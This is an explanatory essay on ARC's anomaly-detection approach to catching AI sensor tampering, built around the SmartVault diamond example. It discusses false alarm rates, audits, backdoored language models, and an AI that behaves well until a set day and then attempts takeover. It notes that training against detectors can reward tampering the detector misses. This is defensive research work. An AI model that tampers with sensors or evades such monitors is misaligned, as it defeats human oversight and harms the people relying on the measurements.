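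The appendix's key requirement is that the model distinguish the ordinary story from all of these alternatives. The model does not have to describe what happened instead, which might involve technology that people don't understand. If someone kidnapped a person and left a lookalike, the model could attribute the resemblance to chance, as long as it did not claim that the original person was still there. Such an answer contains hardly more information than an alarm.

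In a 2022 comment under ARC's proposal for anomaly detection, Christiano called the two "quite similar". In 2021, ARC had used the idea of a usual reason only to judge informally which failures of other methods mattered. By late 2022, the idea was the core of ARC's own method, because ARC understood better how a heuristic argument could represent different reasons for one result. ARC had given up on the earlier approaches, which Christiano described as simple options that required no philosophy, and was trying to define formally what it means for something to happen for the usual reason.

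### Paris, a chair, miasma and a strawberry

The same appendix discusses border cases, where it isn't clear what a correct answer would be. Christiano and colleagues advise researchers to ignore most of these, because a method that failed only there would already be great progress. But the cases are useful for comparing goals, because a question about how something came about often has a definite answer even when a question about what it is does not.

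Suppose Alice asks Bob to pick a random number between 1 and 10, and Bob says 7 because tiny machines in his brain influenced a neuron. Narrow ELK doesn't require the model to report the machines, because people have no explanation for the 7 beyond randomness, and the machines' chemistry is no more strange to people than the detailed chemistry of neurons. Alice then asks for the capital of France, and Bob says "Paris". People explain this answer by saying that Bob knows the capital of France and is inclined to answer honestly. If someone has replaced the part of Bob's brain responsible for this answer with a machine that computes it and makes his neurons produce it, then the claim that he said "Paris" because he learned it in school is plainly false.

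A detector checks whether the usual mechanism produced an answer, and people can ask the same about "Paris" without knowing how a brain stores it. The number 7 is harder for a detector than for a reporter. A reporter can treat the machines as noise because the questioner would, but a detector has no information about what people treat as noise, so it might raise an alarm that narrow ELK doesn't require.

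The chair example involves identity over time. Suppose the model represents the world as constantly changing physical fields, while people think of solid objects that persist. The model should still say yes when asked whether this is the chair someone was sitting on a minute ago, even though it doesn't represent any lasting object. People use the idea of "the same chair" to explain why the chair at 7:06 looks like the chair at 7:05. If someone secretly swapped in a lookalike at 7:05, it would be wrong to say that the chair looks the same because nothing has happened to it. That explanation would be just as wrong if someone replaced the chair piece by piece within that minute, even though people could argue about whether it was still the same chair.

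The usual link between 7:05 and 7:06 is missing in both replacements, so a detector can flag both without settling the argument about identity.

In the miasma case, the human concept is mistaken. People believe that bad air, or miasma, causes flu, while the model represents viruses. If ten people fall ill after a party, Christiano and colleagues would want the model to say that miasma was present, because something real produces the pattern that people use the word for. If a poisoner used the guest list to poison all ten, the model should say there was no miasma, even though people might infer it. Christiano and colleagues wouldn't count a failure here against any method, because the concept is too poor to support unambiguous statements, and they regard choosing the right answer as a problem for philosophy rather than machine learning. A detector with a trusted set of ordinary outbreaks avoids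 that choice, because it only has to find that poisoning produces the illnesses by a different mechanism.

In the strawberry case, someone asks an AI to make a strawberry on a plate from scratch. Nobody can say exactly which arrangements of atoms count as a strawberry, so narrow ELK doesn't have to answer "Is that really a strawberry?" It can instead address where the object came from. Someone picked an ordinary strawberry from a plant, which grew from another plant's seed. Each step has a natural explanation in human terms, and the chain leads back to a plant that existed before the AI did anything strange. For the manufactured strawberry, the best explanation in human terms may be that something happened that people can't understand.

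A detector whose trusted set consists of garden strawberries should flag a manufactured one. The flag is correct, because the strawberry was produced differently, but it doesn't help someone who asked for a manufactured strawberry and wants to know whether it is any good.

### Why narrow answers might be enough

Christiano and colleagues think there is a good chance that narrow answers, such as those about diamonds and chairs, are enough to guide a powerful AI, even though its plans may raise questions that nobody today can answer, such as whether an alien form of life has moral value. If AI systems keep people safe and give them room to become wiser, people can leave the hard questions to their future selves. The question "Are these people safe?" doesn't involve borderline cases in a world that is going well, because something has already gone wrong if it has become unclear whether people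 are alive and healthy.

They sketch how this could determine what an AI should do:

1. A person considers the possible futures that the AI is weighing up and picks the future person whose decisions they would most trust, usually a version of themselves from the next day. Call this delegate H₁.
2. The AI predicts whom H₁ would choose from the same futures. This is H₂, who chooses H₃, and so on.
3. After many rounds, the AI picks the action that it predicts the final delegate would like best.

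Each choice is only about the near future. Suppose H₁ is the person tomorrow if the AI locks the door, and H₁′ is the same person if it doesn't. If H₁ has eaten and H₁′ has missed a meal, today's person can prefer H₁ without having any view about the distant future. Later delegates, who have had more time to learn, gradually form opinions about it.

The sketch depends on four assumptions:

1. It is fairly easy to keep people safe and reasonably happy while an AI carries out complex plans to gain influence that people can use later.
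2. People accept a future in which AI systems mostly wait for them to work out what is good and meanwhile provide only the basics.
3. The AI can reason at a basic level about what people want and what future people would say.
4. The people involved are basically reasonable and can reason about their situation at a similar level.

None of these ensures that the chain leads to a good outcome, because small errors could add up over many rounds. The authors reply that people already take this risk, since everyone's choices today affect who will make their choices tomorrow. This fairly answers the charge that AI creates the problem. But an AI that follows the chain's predicted end could act on the chain's errors long before anyone had lived through them, and the authors say it is not at all clear where the process would lead.

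A detector can provide part of what this scheme needs. Many of the possible delegates would appear in the predicted footage, and the AI could forecast what they would say if questioned. The detector could help check that they really are as they appear. If it doesn't go off, people can compare two futures by what the cameras show, including who has had dinner. But the scheme also uses ELK to ask further questions about the delegates, and a detector can't provide those answers. If something harmful happened out of view and the footage was still accurate, the detector wouldn't go off. If it went off for both futures, it wouldn't help people choose between them.

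Even full narrow ELK wouldn't provide everything the scheme needs. Suppose a marketer who wants to fill the world with paperclips searches all possible advertisements and picks the one that will make a viewer devote their life to paperclips five years later. The viewer sees nothing wrong beforehand and approves of the result afterwards. Narrow ELK can't flag this, because the influence looks like noise to the viewer. Christiano and colleagues suggest comparing many futures that look equally good to the viewer today. If the viewer ends up loving paperclips in only one of them, the AI should discount that one.

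This comparison can also mislead. If most possible atmospheres would slowly drive people mad, the normal one would look like the exception. To correct for that, the AI has to favour conditions like the ones people are adapted to. To allow for a hostile marketer, it also has to work out what would have happened if the marketer had acted differently. The authors think it fairly plausible that this would remain an open problem even after someone had solved narrow ELK.

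### Can the usual mechanism produce a false picture?

The detector aims for less partly because it concerns the predictor's computation, while the owner cares about the diamond. People explain the steady image by saying that there was a diamond and the cameras worked, whereas the detector's explanation is about circuits in the predictor. In the discussion under ARC's proposal, AI safety researcher Ramana Kumar questioned the connection between the computation and the diamond. He suggested that one of these circuits might behave like the rule "objects stay where they are" on every trusted case without representing that rule. In a strange enough case, the circuits might then produce the usual image in the usual way even though the diamond was gone.

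Christiano doubted that this could happen. He asked what would be going on in the room to make the diamond appear undisturbed, and which circuit would treat it as the ordinary case. If the predictor is wrong and the cameras will show an empty pedestal, developers can train it on the new footage. The dangerous case is when the predictor correctly forecasts a false image, but then something in its computation has to account for the falsification. Christiano was willing to assume that the model's concepts are as strange as possible, and would even accept a counterexample with invented physics.

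Another commenter, Vikrant Varma, proposed a model that reasons about deception even on the trusted set, so the explanation of its good behaviour already includes this reasoning. Christiano answered that on the trusted set such reasoning always ends in "tell the truth", so a program can replace it with that constant and still account for all the trusted cases. The simplified explanation then fails when the reasoning leads the model to lie, and the detector raises an alarm. Varma also imagined an alien notion of object permanence that a very capable robber could exploit. Christiano asked what this notion would be and how a model would implement it. Nobody in the exchange produced a worked example, and Christiano agreed that they couldn't settle the matter until someone had defined "explanation".

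The second problem Kumar raised was that the approach might be impossible to refute. A counterexample would need a predictor that "knows" the diamond is gone while the usual explanation still accounts for its prediction. If "knowing" just means that the computation departs from the usual explanation, no counterexample can exist, and ARC would have solved ELK by definition.

Christiano replied that people can recognise clear cases of knowledge without defining it. They can look for a model that obviously distinguishes two mechanisms that no heuristic argument separates. They can also look, without using the concept of knowledge, for a plausible way for training to produce a model that carries out a complex plan to tamper with sensors, where no heuristic argument separates the tampering from the normal case. If ARC ever builds its detector, researchers can test it on real models.

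In a separate comment, Christiano uses an example from number theory to test the idea that distinct mechanisms can always be told apart. A program outputs 1 whenever xⁿ and x leave the same remainder when divided by n. This happens whenever n is prime. It can also happen by coincidence, as it does for every x when n is a Carmichael number such as 561 (3 × 11 × 17). The program therefore produces the same output through two different mechanisms. A small change to the test distinguishes primes from Carmichael numbers. If no fast method could do this, the example would have been a convincing counterexample. Christiano knew of no case where two clearly distinct mechanisms lacked a fast randomised test to separate them, and asked for counterexamples.

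Kumar's charge doesn't hold against the claim that distinct mechanisms can be separated, because a single pair that can't be separated would refute that claim. The charge has more force against a second claim, that if no heuristic argument can separate something, the model doesn't know about it. Christiano called this a fuzzier, philosophical claim.

### Would success prove too much?

In *Implications of automated ontology identification* (2022), Alex Flint and co-authors raised a different doubt, about any method that gets trustworthy answers out of a predictor. They assumed that such a method exists and tried to derive an absurd conclusion. The method starts from an "easy set" of cases that people can label perfectly, and finds a reporter with two guarantees. The first is that the reporter never says "yes" when the truth is "no", though it may wrongly say "no". The second is that it says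 "yes" in at least one case outside the easy set. Both are necessary, because random answers could meet the second alone, and a reporter that memorised the labels and said "no" to everything else would meet the first alone.

Since every "yes" is correct, developers can add the new "yes" cases to the easy set and run the method again. If they can always find a predictor whose computation supports another step, however large the easy set has grown, they can repeat this until the easy set includes all of C, the set of cases the question covers. A narrow set of labels would then produce an oracle that is right about everything in C.

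Flint and co-authors found this hard to believe because people extend their concepts according to their goals. At a paragliding event, the organisers distinguished licensed pilots from unlicensed ones. Then a very experienced pilot arrived from another country without a local licence. The organisers could have adjusted their categories in several sensible ways, and they chose one that suited their purposes. An oracle that extended human concepts to every strange situation would have to make these choices the way people would want. But its training data contained only factual questions, so it is unclear how it would have learned what people value. The write-up presents this as a puzzle and does not formally prove that such an oracle is impossible.

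One reader pointed out that a system can keep improving forever without gaining any interesting ability. For example, a classifier might be able to decide whether essays of up to 100,000 characters are about astrology, and each improvement might let it delete one more space from the end of an essay before judging it. It would handle longer and longer essays correctly, but never learn to judge a long essay that doesn't end in spaces. The authors agreed that they might need a stronger guarantee, such as solving a fixed share of the remaining cases in each round.

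Another reader replied that the write-up first defines C as the cases where the question has an objective answer, which excludes a plan that grinds the diamond to dust inside the vault. Its discussion of where the knowledge of values came from concerns cases where the meaning of the question depends on what people want, and these don't belong in C. If they did, the assumption that developers can always find a suitable predictor would have to hold for them too, and there was never much reason to believe that. Narrow ELK is likewise limited to unambiguous questions. This seems to me to remove the absurd conclusion, though it is still hard to recognise where the unambiguous cases end.

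To illustrate that remaining problem, suppose a surgical robot turns a pet dog into its exact mirror image. All its organs work, but the dog starves because its body can't use any food on Earth. Someone who has never heard of this effect would ask only "Is the dog healthy?", and a reporter that learned the concept from ordinary dogs might say yes. A mirror-image diamond, however, is as good as the original. The write-up's defenders argued that a reporter can't tell the harmless reversal from the deadly one without knowing what people value in dogs and diamonds. The reader who prompted the example accepted that such cases are unclear, but still expected a large range of new cases to be definitely safe to judge. Another reader suggested letting the reporter answer "ambiguous", so that a planner could look for plans where the answer is a clear yes.

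A detector doesn't have to extend the concept of health to new cases. Dogs in the trusted set walk and turn around, so the explanation of why they look healthy has to cover those changes. None of them has been turned into a mirror image, so a detector would probably flag both that operation and the mirror-image diamond. It can do this without any knowledge of values, but its flags don't show the owner that only the dog is in danger.

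Running the detector repeatedly would not produce a full answer. Developers could add every case that passes to the trusted set and run the search again, but those cases passed because the existing explanation already covered them, so the trusted set would grow without gaining a new mechanism.

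## What is lost when the detector says only that something is off?

Suppose the planner proposes a plan, the forecast shows the diamond on its pedestal, and the detector raises an alarm. The operator now knows that the usual explanation doesn't account for the forecast. A reporter that translated correctly would give the operator much more to act on.

| What the operator wants to know | What a correct reporter would answer | What the operator learns from an alarm |
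|---|---|---|
| What will happen? | "A robber will swap the diamond for a fake" | The image won't come about in the usual way |
| How bad is it? | "The diamond will leave the building" | Nothing |
| Which of two flagged plans is safer? | "The diamond stays under plan A but not under plan B" | Nothing reliable |
| What label should the case get in training? | "Diamond stolen" | Only "unusual" |

A detector that returns a number doesn't fill these gaps, because the number doesn't measure harm. In the earlier example with four reasons, a rare harmless reason and tampering both scored zero.

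*An AI-Based Public Health Data Monitoring System* (2025) describes a comparable alerting system that treated high-priority and low-priority alarms alike. Reviewers had to click through to the raw data to find out what had happened, and they became fatigued and missed important events.

When the detector flags nothing, the operator learns only that the case resembles the trusted set. In 2023 Daniel Filan, who hosts the AI safety podcast AXRP, asked ARC researcher Mark Xu about an AI that intends to behave well until day 50 and then take over, and that checks the date each day. Xu expects a detector to catch this on day 50, for the reason Christiano gave in reply to Varma: a check that always came out the same way in training now comes out differently. But for the first 49 days the AI does exactly what it did in training, so there is nothing to flag. A reporter that could answer questions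 about the AI's plans might reveal the planned takeover on day 1.

### What the operator can do about an alarm

The simplest response to a flagged plan is to discard it, which doesn't require knowing what is wrong with it. The SmartVault's planner can then take the best of the plans that pass. ARC suggests choosing only plans under which the diamond appears safe and could not plausibly appear safe for an abnormal reason.

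The rule works as long as some good plan passes. If a thief arrives with a tool that never appeared in the trusted cases, every effective defence may be new enough to set off the alarm. The operator then has to choose between a plan whose forecast shows an empty pedestal and one whose forecast shows a diamond for an unknown reason. Xu gives the example of a meteor heading for Earth. An AI might do something extraordinary to deflect it, or might use the distraction to attack people, and the operator could not tell which from the alarm. Stopping the AI can also do damage if it already runs something people depend on, such as a power grid. ARC accepts that a temporary shutdown could cause a catastrophe.

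If there is time, people can audit the flagged case. In the interview with Filan, Xu describes a routine for this. Developers approve every mechanism that was at work in training and flag everything else. People then inspect each flagged case and add its mechanism to the approved list if it turns out to be harmless. Otherwise, they retrain the AI to avoid what it did. Xu thinks this could work in a world that doesn't change too fast, where the AI doesn't need to take new actions that people don't understand.

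An alarm without an explanation is useful because it helps people decide where to focus their effort. An auditor of a company run by AI systems might normally read only the accounts, but if the detector flags a month, the auditor might also phone the bank and trace every payment made that month.

However, an audit will still leave people unsure if the tampering defeats every check they know, because detecting an anomaly doesn't give them a better way to examine the world. Xu imagines an AI that has taken over every sensor, so that even a survivor with access to all of them could not tell whether anyone else was alive.

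In other cases the harm comes before the audit. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) tests detectors that look for signs that an attacker has taken control of an AI agent, a system that acts through tools such as email and payment services. The detectors examine records of finished sessions, so they can identify a hijacking but not prevent it. The SmartVault's detector examines a forecast before anyone carries out the plan, so the owner can still prevent a theft if the audit finishes before the thief reaches the diamond.

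To retrain a planner, developers need a label that marks which plans are harmful. If an audit has established that the diamond would be stolen, they can train the planner against that plan. Otherwise they have only the detector's flag, and if they use it as the label, they penalise any harmless plans it flags along with the harmful ones. Training against the flag also rewards any change that avoids it, including a switch to tampering that the detector misses. Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*, name this as a gap in their own work, because they tested detectors on fixed sets of examples and did not train any AI to evade them. Retraining also changes the weights that an explanation refers to, so developers must check that the explanation still holds or search for a new one.

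Adding a mechanism to the approved list because it was harmless in one case can make the detector miss a later theft. Suppose a plan has someone clean the camera while the screen shows a stored image of the diamond. The detector flags the plan, and an audit finds that the diamond never moved. The audit cleared only this case, but the developers add the mechanism behind it to the list. If that mechanism is "the screen shows a stored image", the detector will also pass a theft carried out behind a stored image. The developers can't easily see this danger because nobody has named the mechanism. A reporter would have identified what the plan and the theft had in common.

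When neither an audit nor a label is available, a conservative fallback is to treat every unexplained flag as bad, discard the plan, and train the AI to avoid others like it. This protects the diamond from any tampering the detector catches, and nobody has to understand the flagged case. But it also rules out some useful behaviour. ARC thinks this loss may be acceptable, because an AI confined to familiar mechanisms could still outperform people, and in many cases could use defences that no human would understand, provided the diamond still appeared on camera for the same reason as before. However, false alarms will tend to fall on unusual plans, which are the reason for using an AI at all.

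### How many alarms are real?

These responses also depend on how often an alarm is real. When tampering is rare, even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms. Suppose one plan in 100,000 involves tampering, and the detector flags 95% of tampered plans and 1% of harmless ones. Out of 100,000 plans, it flags about 1,000 harmless ones and, on average, 0.95 tampered ones, so an operator who audits every flagged plan can expect to find about one real case.

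If π is the share of cases that involve tampering, t is the share of those cases that the detector catches, and f is the share of harmless cases that it flags, then the share of alarms that are real is πt / (πt + (1 − π)f). The table gives this share for three values of f.

| False alarm rate | Harmless plans flagged per 100,000 | Tampered plans flagged, on average | Alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
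| 1% | 1,000 | 0.95 | About 1 in 1,050 |
| 0.1% | 100 | 0.95 | About 1 in 106 |
| 0.001% | 1 | 0.95 | About 1 in 2 |

Catching more of the tampering would hardly change this. With a false alarm rate of 1%, even a detector that caught every tampered plan would be right only about once in 1,000 alarms. Cutting the false alarm rate to 0.001% would make about half of the alarms real, and an operator could investigate two alarms in 100,000 plans very thoroughly.

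Such a low rate is hard to confirm. Developers would need to run the detector on about 300,000 harmless plans without a false alarm to be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.001%.

The detector with a 1% false alarm rate is still informative. An alarm makes tampering about 95 times as likely, and the absence of an alarm reduces its probability from one in 100,000 to about one in two million. The second figure assumes that the detector also catches 95% of new kinds of tampering, which nobody can check in advance. How much the false alarms matter depends on the response to them. A planner with many alternatives loses little by discarding 1,000 plans in 100,000, but a thorough audit of 1,000 plans could be far too expensive.

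Published test results can hide this problem because most test sets contain far more bad cases than real use would. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) reports that at least 97% of a detector's alarms were real, but 87% of the test runs were failures. The paper warns that most alarms would be false at realistic failure rates. If 2% of sessions contained attacks, one of the detectors that Abbasi and colleagues tested would raise about 12 false alarms for every real one.

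False alarms also add up when a detector checks each step of a task. *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026) describes a detector that checks each of an AI agent's calls for information leaks. It was set to flag 5% of harmless calls, and it flagged at least one call in 59% of episodes.

Xu suggests that the false alarm rate could be very low if new cases come from the same distribution as the trusted set. With a million trusted cases, any harmless mechanism that occurs much more often than once in a million cases will almost certainly appear in the trusted set, so a detector that flags everything new should raise a false alarm only about once in a million cases. That estimate holds for a single rare mechanism but not for many. If there are 10,000 harmless mechanisms, each at work in one case in a million, about 37% of them will be missing from the trusted set by chance, and together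 the missing ones will account for roughly 0.37% of new cases. The detector would flag all of these, so its false alarm rate would be thousands of times Xu's estimate.

Using two detectors can reduce false alarms. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* proposes a monitor that uses little compute and flags generously, followed by one that uses more compute to check what was flagged. If each had the error rates in the example and their mistakes were independent, about 10 harmless plans in 100,000 would set off both, and about one double alarm in 12 would be real. The mistakes probably wouldn't be independent, though, because an unusual but harmless plan that sets off one detector is likely to set off the other.

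### Getting some of the detail back

Developers could recover part of what a reporter offers by building several detectors, one for each regularity, which together give a crude set of yes-or-no answers. One might cover "the diamond appears to stay in place", another "the guard appears unharmed" and a third "the door appears closed". If only the diamond's detector goes off, the operator knows that the guard and the door appear as they do for the usual reasons. The developers have to name each outcome, describe what it looks like on the sensors and collect trusted cases for it, but they don't have to name anything inside the predictor.

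These answers are limited in two ways. An alarm means "not confirmed" rather than "no", since the diamond may still be safe when the camera shows a stored image. The detectors also cover only outcomes that sensors normally show, so none of them can locate the diamond if it is in a robber's bag that no camera can see into. ARC wanted ELK to produce a single reporter that could answer questions about a whole network of related concepts, and a collection of separate detectors falls well short of that. Using many detectors also increases false alarms. If a hundred detectors each had a 1% false alarm rate and erred independently, only 37% of harmless plans would pass all of them.

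Xu thinks people could also use regularities to make requests, such as asking an AI to put a strawberry or some iron in front of them so that it appears there for the normal reason. Xu is much less sure how they could ask for a better camera. If they installed a sixth camera themselves, a detector built on five would ignore it until they collected a new trusted set that included its footage.

A more ambitious hope is to bootstrap by using a tampering detector to secure some measurements, then using those measurements to answer further questions. To find out whether a plan will crack the building's foundations, for example, the operator could add an engineer's inspection to the plan and have the predictor forecast the engineer's report. If a detector trained on honest inspections flags nothing, the operator can rely on the forecast. This could work for any question that an inspection can settle.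 But people would have to name the thing inspected and know how to inspect it, so the method wouldn't work for events that human concepts don't cover.

Bootstrapping would start from a problem that Roger and colleagues think is notably easier than eliciting arbitrary knowledge, though they call this view quite speculative. It requires one named outcome, such as "the diamond is in the vault", and measurements of it that can agree or disagree with each other. A single yes-or-no reading isn't enough. They give two reasons for optimism:

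- Failed tampering often leaves evidence. If an AI hacks one of two cameras, the footage is inconsistent, whereas an honest defence that fails just leaves an empty pedestal on both.
- Tampering changes the reason why the measurements agree, as ARC also argues.

To illustrate the second reason, Roger and colleagues imagine a robot called Rob that knows mechanically how the predictor works on trusted cases but understands only formally precise questions. People ask Rob to trace how the predictor arrived at the first measurement and to infer the others from that. In an honest case, the trace passes through a computation that normally drives every measurement, so Rob can infer the rest. In a tampered case, the first measurement arises in an unfamiliar way, and Rob has no basis for inferring the others. The operator would know that something was wrong but could not ask Rob where the diamond had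 gone.

The scheme assumes that the predictor computes something like "the diamond is in the vault" once and uses it for all the measurements, which may not be true. Another weakness is that evidence from failed tampering can't distinguish an AI that corrupts the sensors from one that protects them against other people. If a thief attacks the cameras and the AI successfully defends them, a slightly worse defence would have left signs of tampering, and so would a slightly worse attack by the AI itself.

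Developers could also pass flagged cases to interpretability researchers, who try to work out what the parts of a network do. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* recommends this division of labour. In the toy network with three nodes, an alarm lets researchers focus on a node that had never mattered before. By comparing the cases in which it is active, they may discover that it represents a screen in front of the camera. To describe the theft, they need human names for that node and for whatever it affects. They still have to translate, but only a small part of the network and only after an alarm. If that part has no counterpart among human concepts, they are no better off than the people who tried to build a reporter.

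A detector may be able to sort the alarms before people review them. The same paper describes a language model with two backdoors, which are hidden behaviours trained into a model and set off by a particular trigger. The method slightly disturbs the model's weights and compares how its loss changes on different inputs. Inputs that set off one backdoor formed a cluster separate from normal inputs and from those that set off the other. The clusters are unlabelled, but they could save a great deal of auditing. If 1,000 false alarms fell into 20 clusters, people could begin with a few cases from each. They would still need to check that no cluster mixed tampering with something harmless.

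The most detailed answers come from methods that locate a fault in a causal model, a diagram of which variables affect which. Suhr, Kaltenpoth and Vreeken (2026), in *Root Cause Analysis of Measurement and Mechanistic Anomalies*, distinguish two kinds of fault. In their model, every variable has a true value and a recorded value, which are normally equal. A measurement anomaly replaces only the recorded value, so it has no effect on anything else. A mechanistic anomaly replaces the true value, and the change spreads to whatever that variable affects. ("Mechanism" here means a process in the world and not a computation inside a network.)

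Suppose X affects Y, and Y affects Z. If someone records Y wrongly, the recorded value fits neither X nor Z. If Y itself has changed for an unusual reason, it doesn't fit X, but Z still follows from it as usual. Because the method searches for the set of faults that best explains the data and favors small sets, it attributes the first pattern to one bad reading of Y instead of two simultaneous changes in the world.

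The researchers applied the method to records of New York taxi rides. One record gave a distance of 9.4 miles for a ride that lasted 0.2 minutes, cost $2.50 and ended almost where it began. The method identified the distance as a recording error, since the taxi would otherwise have travelled at more than three times the speed of sound. Another ride, of 1.8 miles, cost $52. The method correctly attributed this to a change in how the fare was set, as the ride was charged at the flat rate for John F. Kennedy Airport.

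A bare alarm doesn't give this kind of answer, but producing it takes a lot of human knowledge. Every variable in the taxi data, such as distance, time, fare and tip, already had a name and a recorded value. The method also needs a causal diagram, supplied by people or learned from the data, and so far it works only on tables. Even with unlimited data, it can't tell the two kinds of fault apart for a variable that affects no other variable in the diagram. If the only record of the diamond is a camera image and nothing else in the diagram depends on the diamond, an image of an empty pedestal could mean a theft or a broken camera. A pressure plate under the diamond would help to distinguish them.

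Deliberate tampering is a harder case than a broken camera. The preference for few faults suits accidents, which seldom strike several sensors at once, but a capable planner would corrupt the camera and the pressure plate together. Their readings would then agree, and the method would find no anomaly. It would have to work on the predictor's internal variables instead, where the tampering does leave a trace. The operator could interpret the result only after someone had established which of those variables stand for the diamond, the camera and the plate.

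## Can the detector allow a new way of protecting the diamond and still catch tampering?

An operator who discards every flagged plan will also discard good plans that work in a new way. ARC set out this problem in an appendix to its 2022 proposal, using three histories that all end with the sensors showing a safe diamond:

1. Nobody tries to steal the diamond.
2. Someone tries, and a clever defence stops them.
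3. A thief takes the diamond and tampers with the sensors to hide the theft.

Suppose the trusted set contains only the first history. The ε procedure raises an alarm when a forecast depends on reasons that hardly mattered in the trusted cases, so it should catch the third history. But a program can account for the trusted cases without any steps about defences, and a program without those steps can't account for the second history. ARC worries that the method is therefore too sensitive and would flag a creative defence just as it flags tampering.

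Developers could add defended cases to the trusted set, but this would only help with defences that people already know, not the ones they want the AI to invent. If only a very capable AI can carry out a defence, people may have no way to collect trusted examples of it, because an AI that capable could also have faked the result.

In the discussion under ARC's proposal, the commenter Vaniver argued that important cases are typically like this. People might ask an AI for a safe cure for a currently untreatable cancer, and no trusted case could show a patient recovering that way. Christiano answered that the patient should appear on camera for the normal reason but doesn't have to remain healthy for the normal reason. A cured patient climbs the stairs because their body works, like anyone else's, and only the reason it works is new. Vaniver doubted that this answer would extend to designs for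 a Dyson sphere, a shell of solar collectors around a star. Nobody has seen one, so no trusted case shows even what a working one looks like.

In a stranger example from Matolcsi (2025), a robber sends a swarm of nanobots (microscopic robots) to carry off the diamond. The AI builds its own swarm and shoots them down, and the diamond falls back into place without leaving the vault. Matolcsi found it hard to believe that any boundary would group this battle with a quiet night and still separate both from tampering.

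Others at ARC agreed that a detector based only on examples would raise false alarms in such cases, but they expected fewer of them. Matolcsi thought a slightly unusual drill might set off the alarm, while the others thought it would take something more outlandish. Matolcsi wasn't sure this was a real disagreement, since nobody had an algorithm whose false alarms they could predict.

### Where to cut the history

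In the interview with Filan, Xu summed up the aim as "for the normal reason, for any reason", meaning that the diamond may be in the vault for any reason but must appear on camera for the normal one. A history where nobody comes and a history where a defence works differ only until the diamond is safe. In a history with tampering, the camera shows the same picture even though the diamond is never safe. A detector that ignored everything before "the diamond is safe" and checked everything after it would therefore judge all three cases correctly.

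To allow a new way of protecting the diamond and still catch tampering, the detector has to know where in the predictor's computation "the diamond is safe" occurs. A direct translator needs the same information, and anomaly detection was attractive because it seemed not to need it. A detector that examines the whole history can treat the predictor's steps as unlabelled, but one that allows anomalies in the first half has to find where that half ends.

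Filan imagined an AI that has always protected the diamond by building walls, until the devil appears and challenges it to a game of chess for the diamond. The AI must now think about chess, which it has never done before. Xu first tried to avoid the problem by having the detector examine only the part that predicts the outcome and the part that judges the image, so that strange thinking in the planner wouldn't count against the plan. Filan objected that developers would then have to find the border between planning and evaluation inside one large network, or else build the two separately.

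The SmartVault's separate planner doesn't solve this, because the predictor has to forecast the chess game to forecast whether the diamond will still be there. The new mechanism therefore appears in the predictor's computation too. Xu conceded that winning at chess is probably a different mechanism from building a wall, and called this the heart of the "out-of-distribution" half of the problem, where new cases differ in kind from the trusted ones.

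ARC sees no way for a detector with only one sensor to allow new ways of protecting the diamond and still catch tampering. "Nobody came", "the diamond is safe" and "light from the diamond reaches the lens" are all part of the normal reason the camera shows a diamond, and the camera's reading doesn't single out any of them. A second sensor that works differently gives a program something to compare with the camera.

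### Two sensors and one cause

In Xu's example, a camera checks for something that looks like a diamond, and a scale checks for something that weighs as much as one. The diamond is present in half of the trusted cases, so each sensor is on half the time. If the sensors were independent, both would be on in ½ × ½ = 25% of cases. Both are actually on in 50% of cases, so something connects them.

Covariance measures the size of this connection. Write A = 1 when the camera is on, B = 1 when the scale is on, and 0 otherwise. Then

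Cov(A, B) = P(both on) − P(A on) × P(B on) = 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25.

Let D be 1 when the diamond is present and 0 when it isn't. D's variance is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, which accounts for the sensors' whole covariance if both simply follow D. A program that looks for the source of that covariance can find D without knowing what D stands for.

ARC calls this triangulation. The program traces the causes of the two readings backwards and stops at the first one they share. "Nobody came" also causes both readings, but it lies further back and affects both through "the diamond is safe".

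To apply this to a new case, the program looks for a set of steps from the explanation that meets four conditions:

1. It accounts for at least 1 − ε of the tendency of the two sensors to come on together in the trusted cases.
2. It accounts for the camera being on in the new case.
3. It accounts for the scale being on in the new case.
4. It does not account for both being on together in the new case.

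If such a set exists, the program raises an alarm. The second and third conditions allow a new defence because they require the program to include whatever actually produced each reading, however unfamiliar.

Xu admits that the fourth condition sounds absurd, because anyone who knows that the camera is on and that the scale is on also knows that both are on. But independence is the default assumption in a heuristic argument, so the explanations of why the camera is on, why the scale is on and why they come on together can be three separate steps. Xu hopes that a program can keep the first two steps and leave out the third.

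Random sensor errors show which connecting steps the program can leave out. Suppose that when there is no diamond, each of the two sensors wrongly comes on in one case in a thousand, independently of the other. Both then come on in one such case in a million, and these double errors make up about a millionth of all the cases where both sensors are on. With ε = 0.001, the program can treat double errors as impossible. It must keep the step from the diamond to both sensors, because that step accounts for nearly all of the remaining cases.

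If someone later sets off both sensors on purpose, the assumption that removes a millionth of the pattern in the trusted cases removes all of it in the new case. The program raises an alarm because of this mismatch.

### Five levers

Xu then adds a choice of plans. A robber is coming, which never happened in the trusted cases. The predictor's input is the position of five levers, which cost $1 each to pull. Pulling levers 1, 2 and 3 builds a wall that stops the robber. Lever 4 turns on the first sensor and lever 5 turns on the second, whether or not the diamond is there.

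A planner that picks the cheapest way to have both sensors on will pull levers 4 and 5 for $2, since the wall costs $3. The original ε procedure would flag both plans, because walls and faked readings are equally new. The table instead shows the verdict on each plan under the four conditions. Xu discusses the first two plans, and the verdicts on the others follow from the same rule.

| Levers pulled | Cost | What happens | Can the program explain each reading without explaining both together? | Alarm? |
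|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and 5 | $2 | The robber takes the diamond and both sensors are on | Yes, by dropping the step that connects the two fakes | Yes |
| 1, 2 and 3 | $3 | The wall stops the robber | No | No |
| 1, 2, 3 and 4 | $4 | The wall stops the robber and the first sensor is also forced on | No, because only the diamond explains the second sensor | No |
| All five | $5 | The wall stops the robber and both sensors are also forced on | Yes, by using the fakes and ignoring the wall | Yes |

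In the $3 plan, the program has to include the wall, because without it the diamond would be gone and neither sensor would be on. Random errors can't explain the readings, since none occurred in this case. Once the program includes the wall, it derives "the diamond is safe". The trusted cases force it to keep the step from there to both sensors, so it must also derive that both are on.

The $5 plan sets off a false alarm, since the diamond is safe. This does little harm here because the $3 plan is cheaper and passes. But the rule tests whether the readings depend on the diamond, so a plan that keeps the diamond safe can still fail if someone has also faked every reading.

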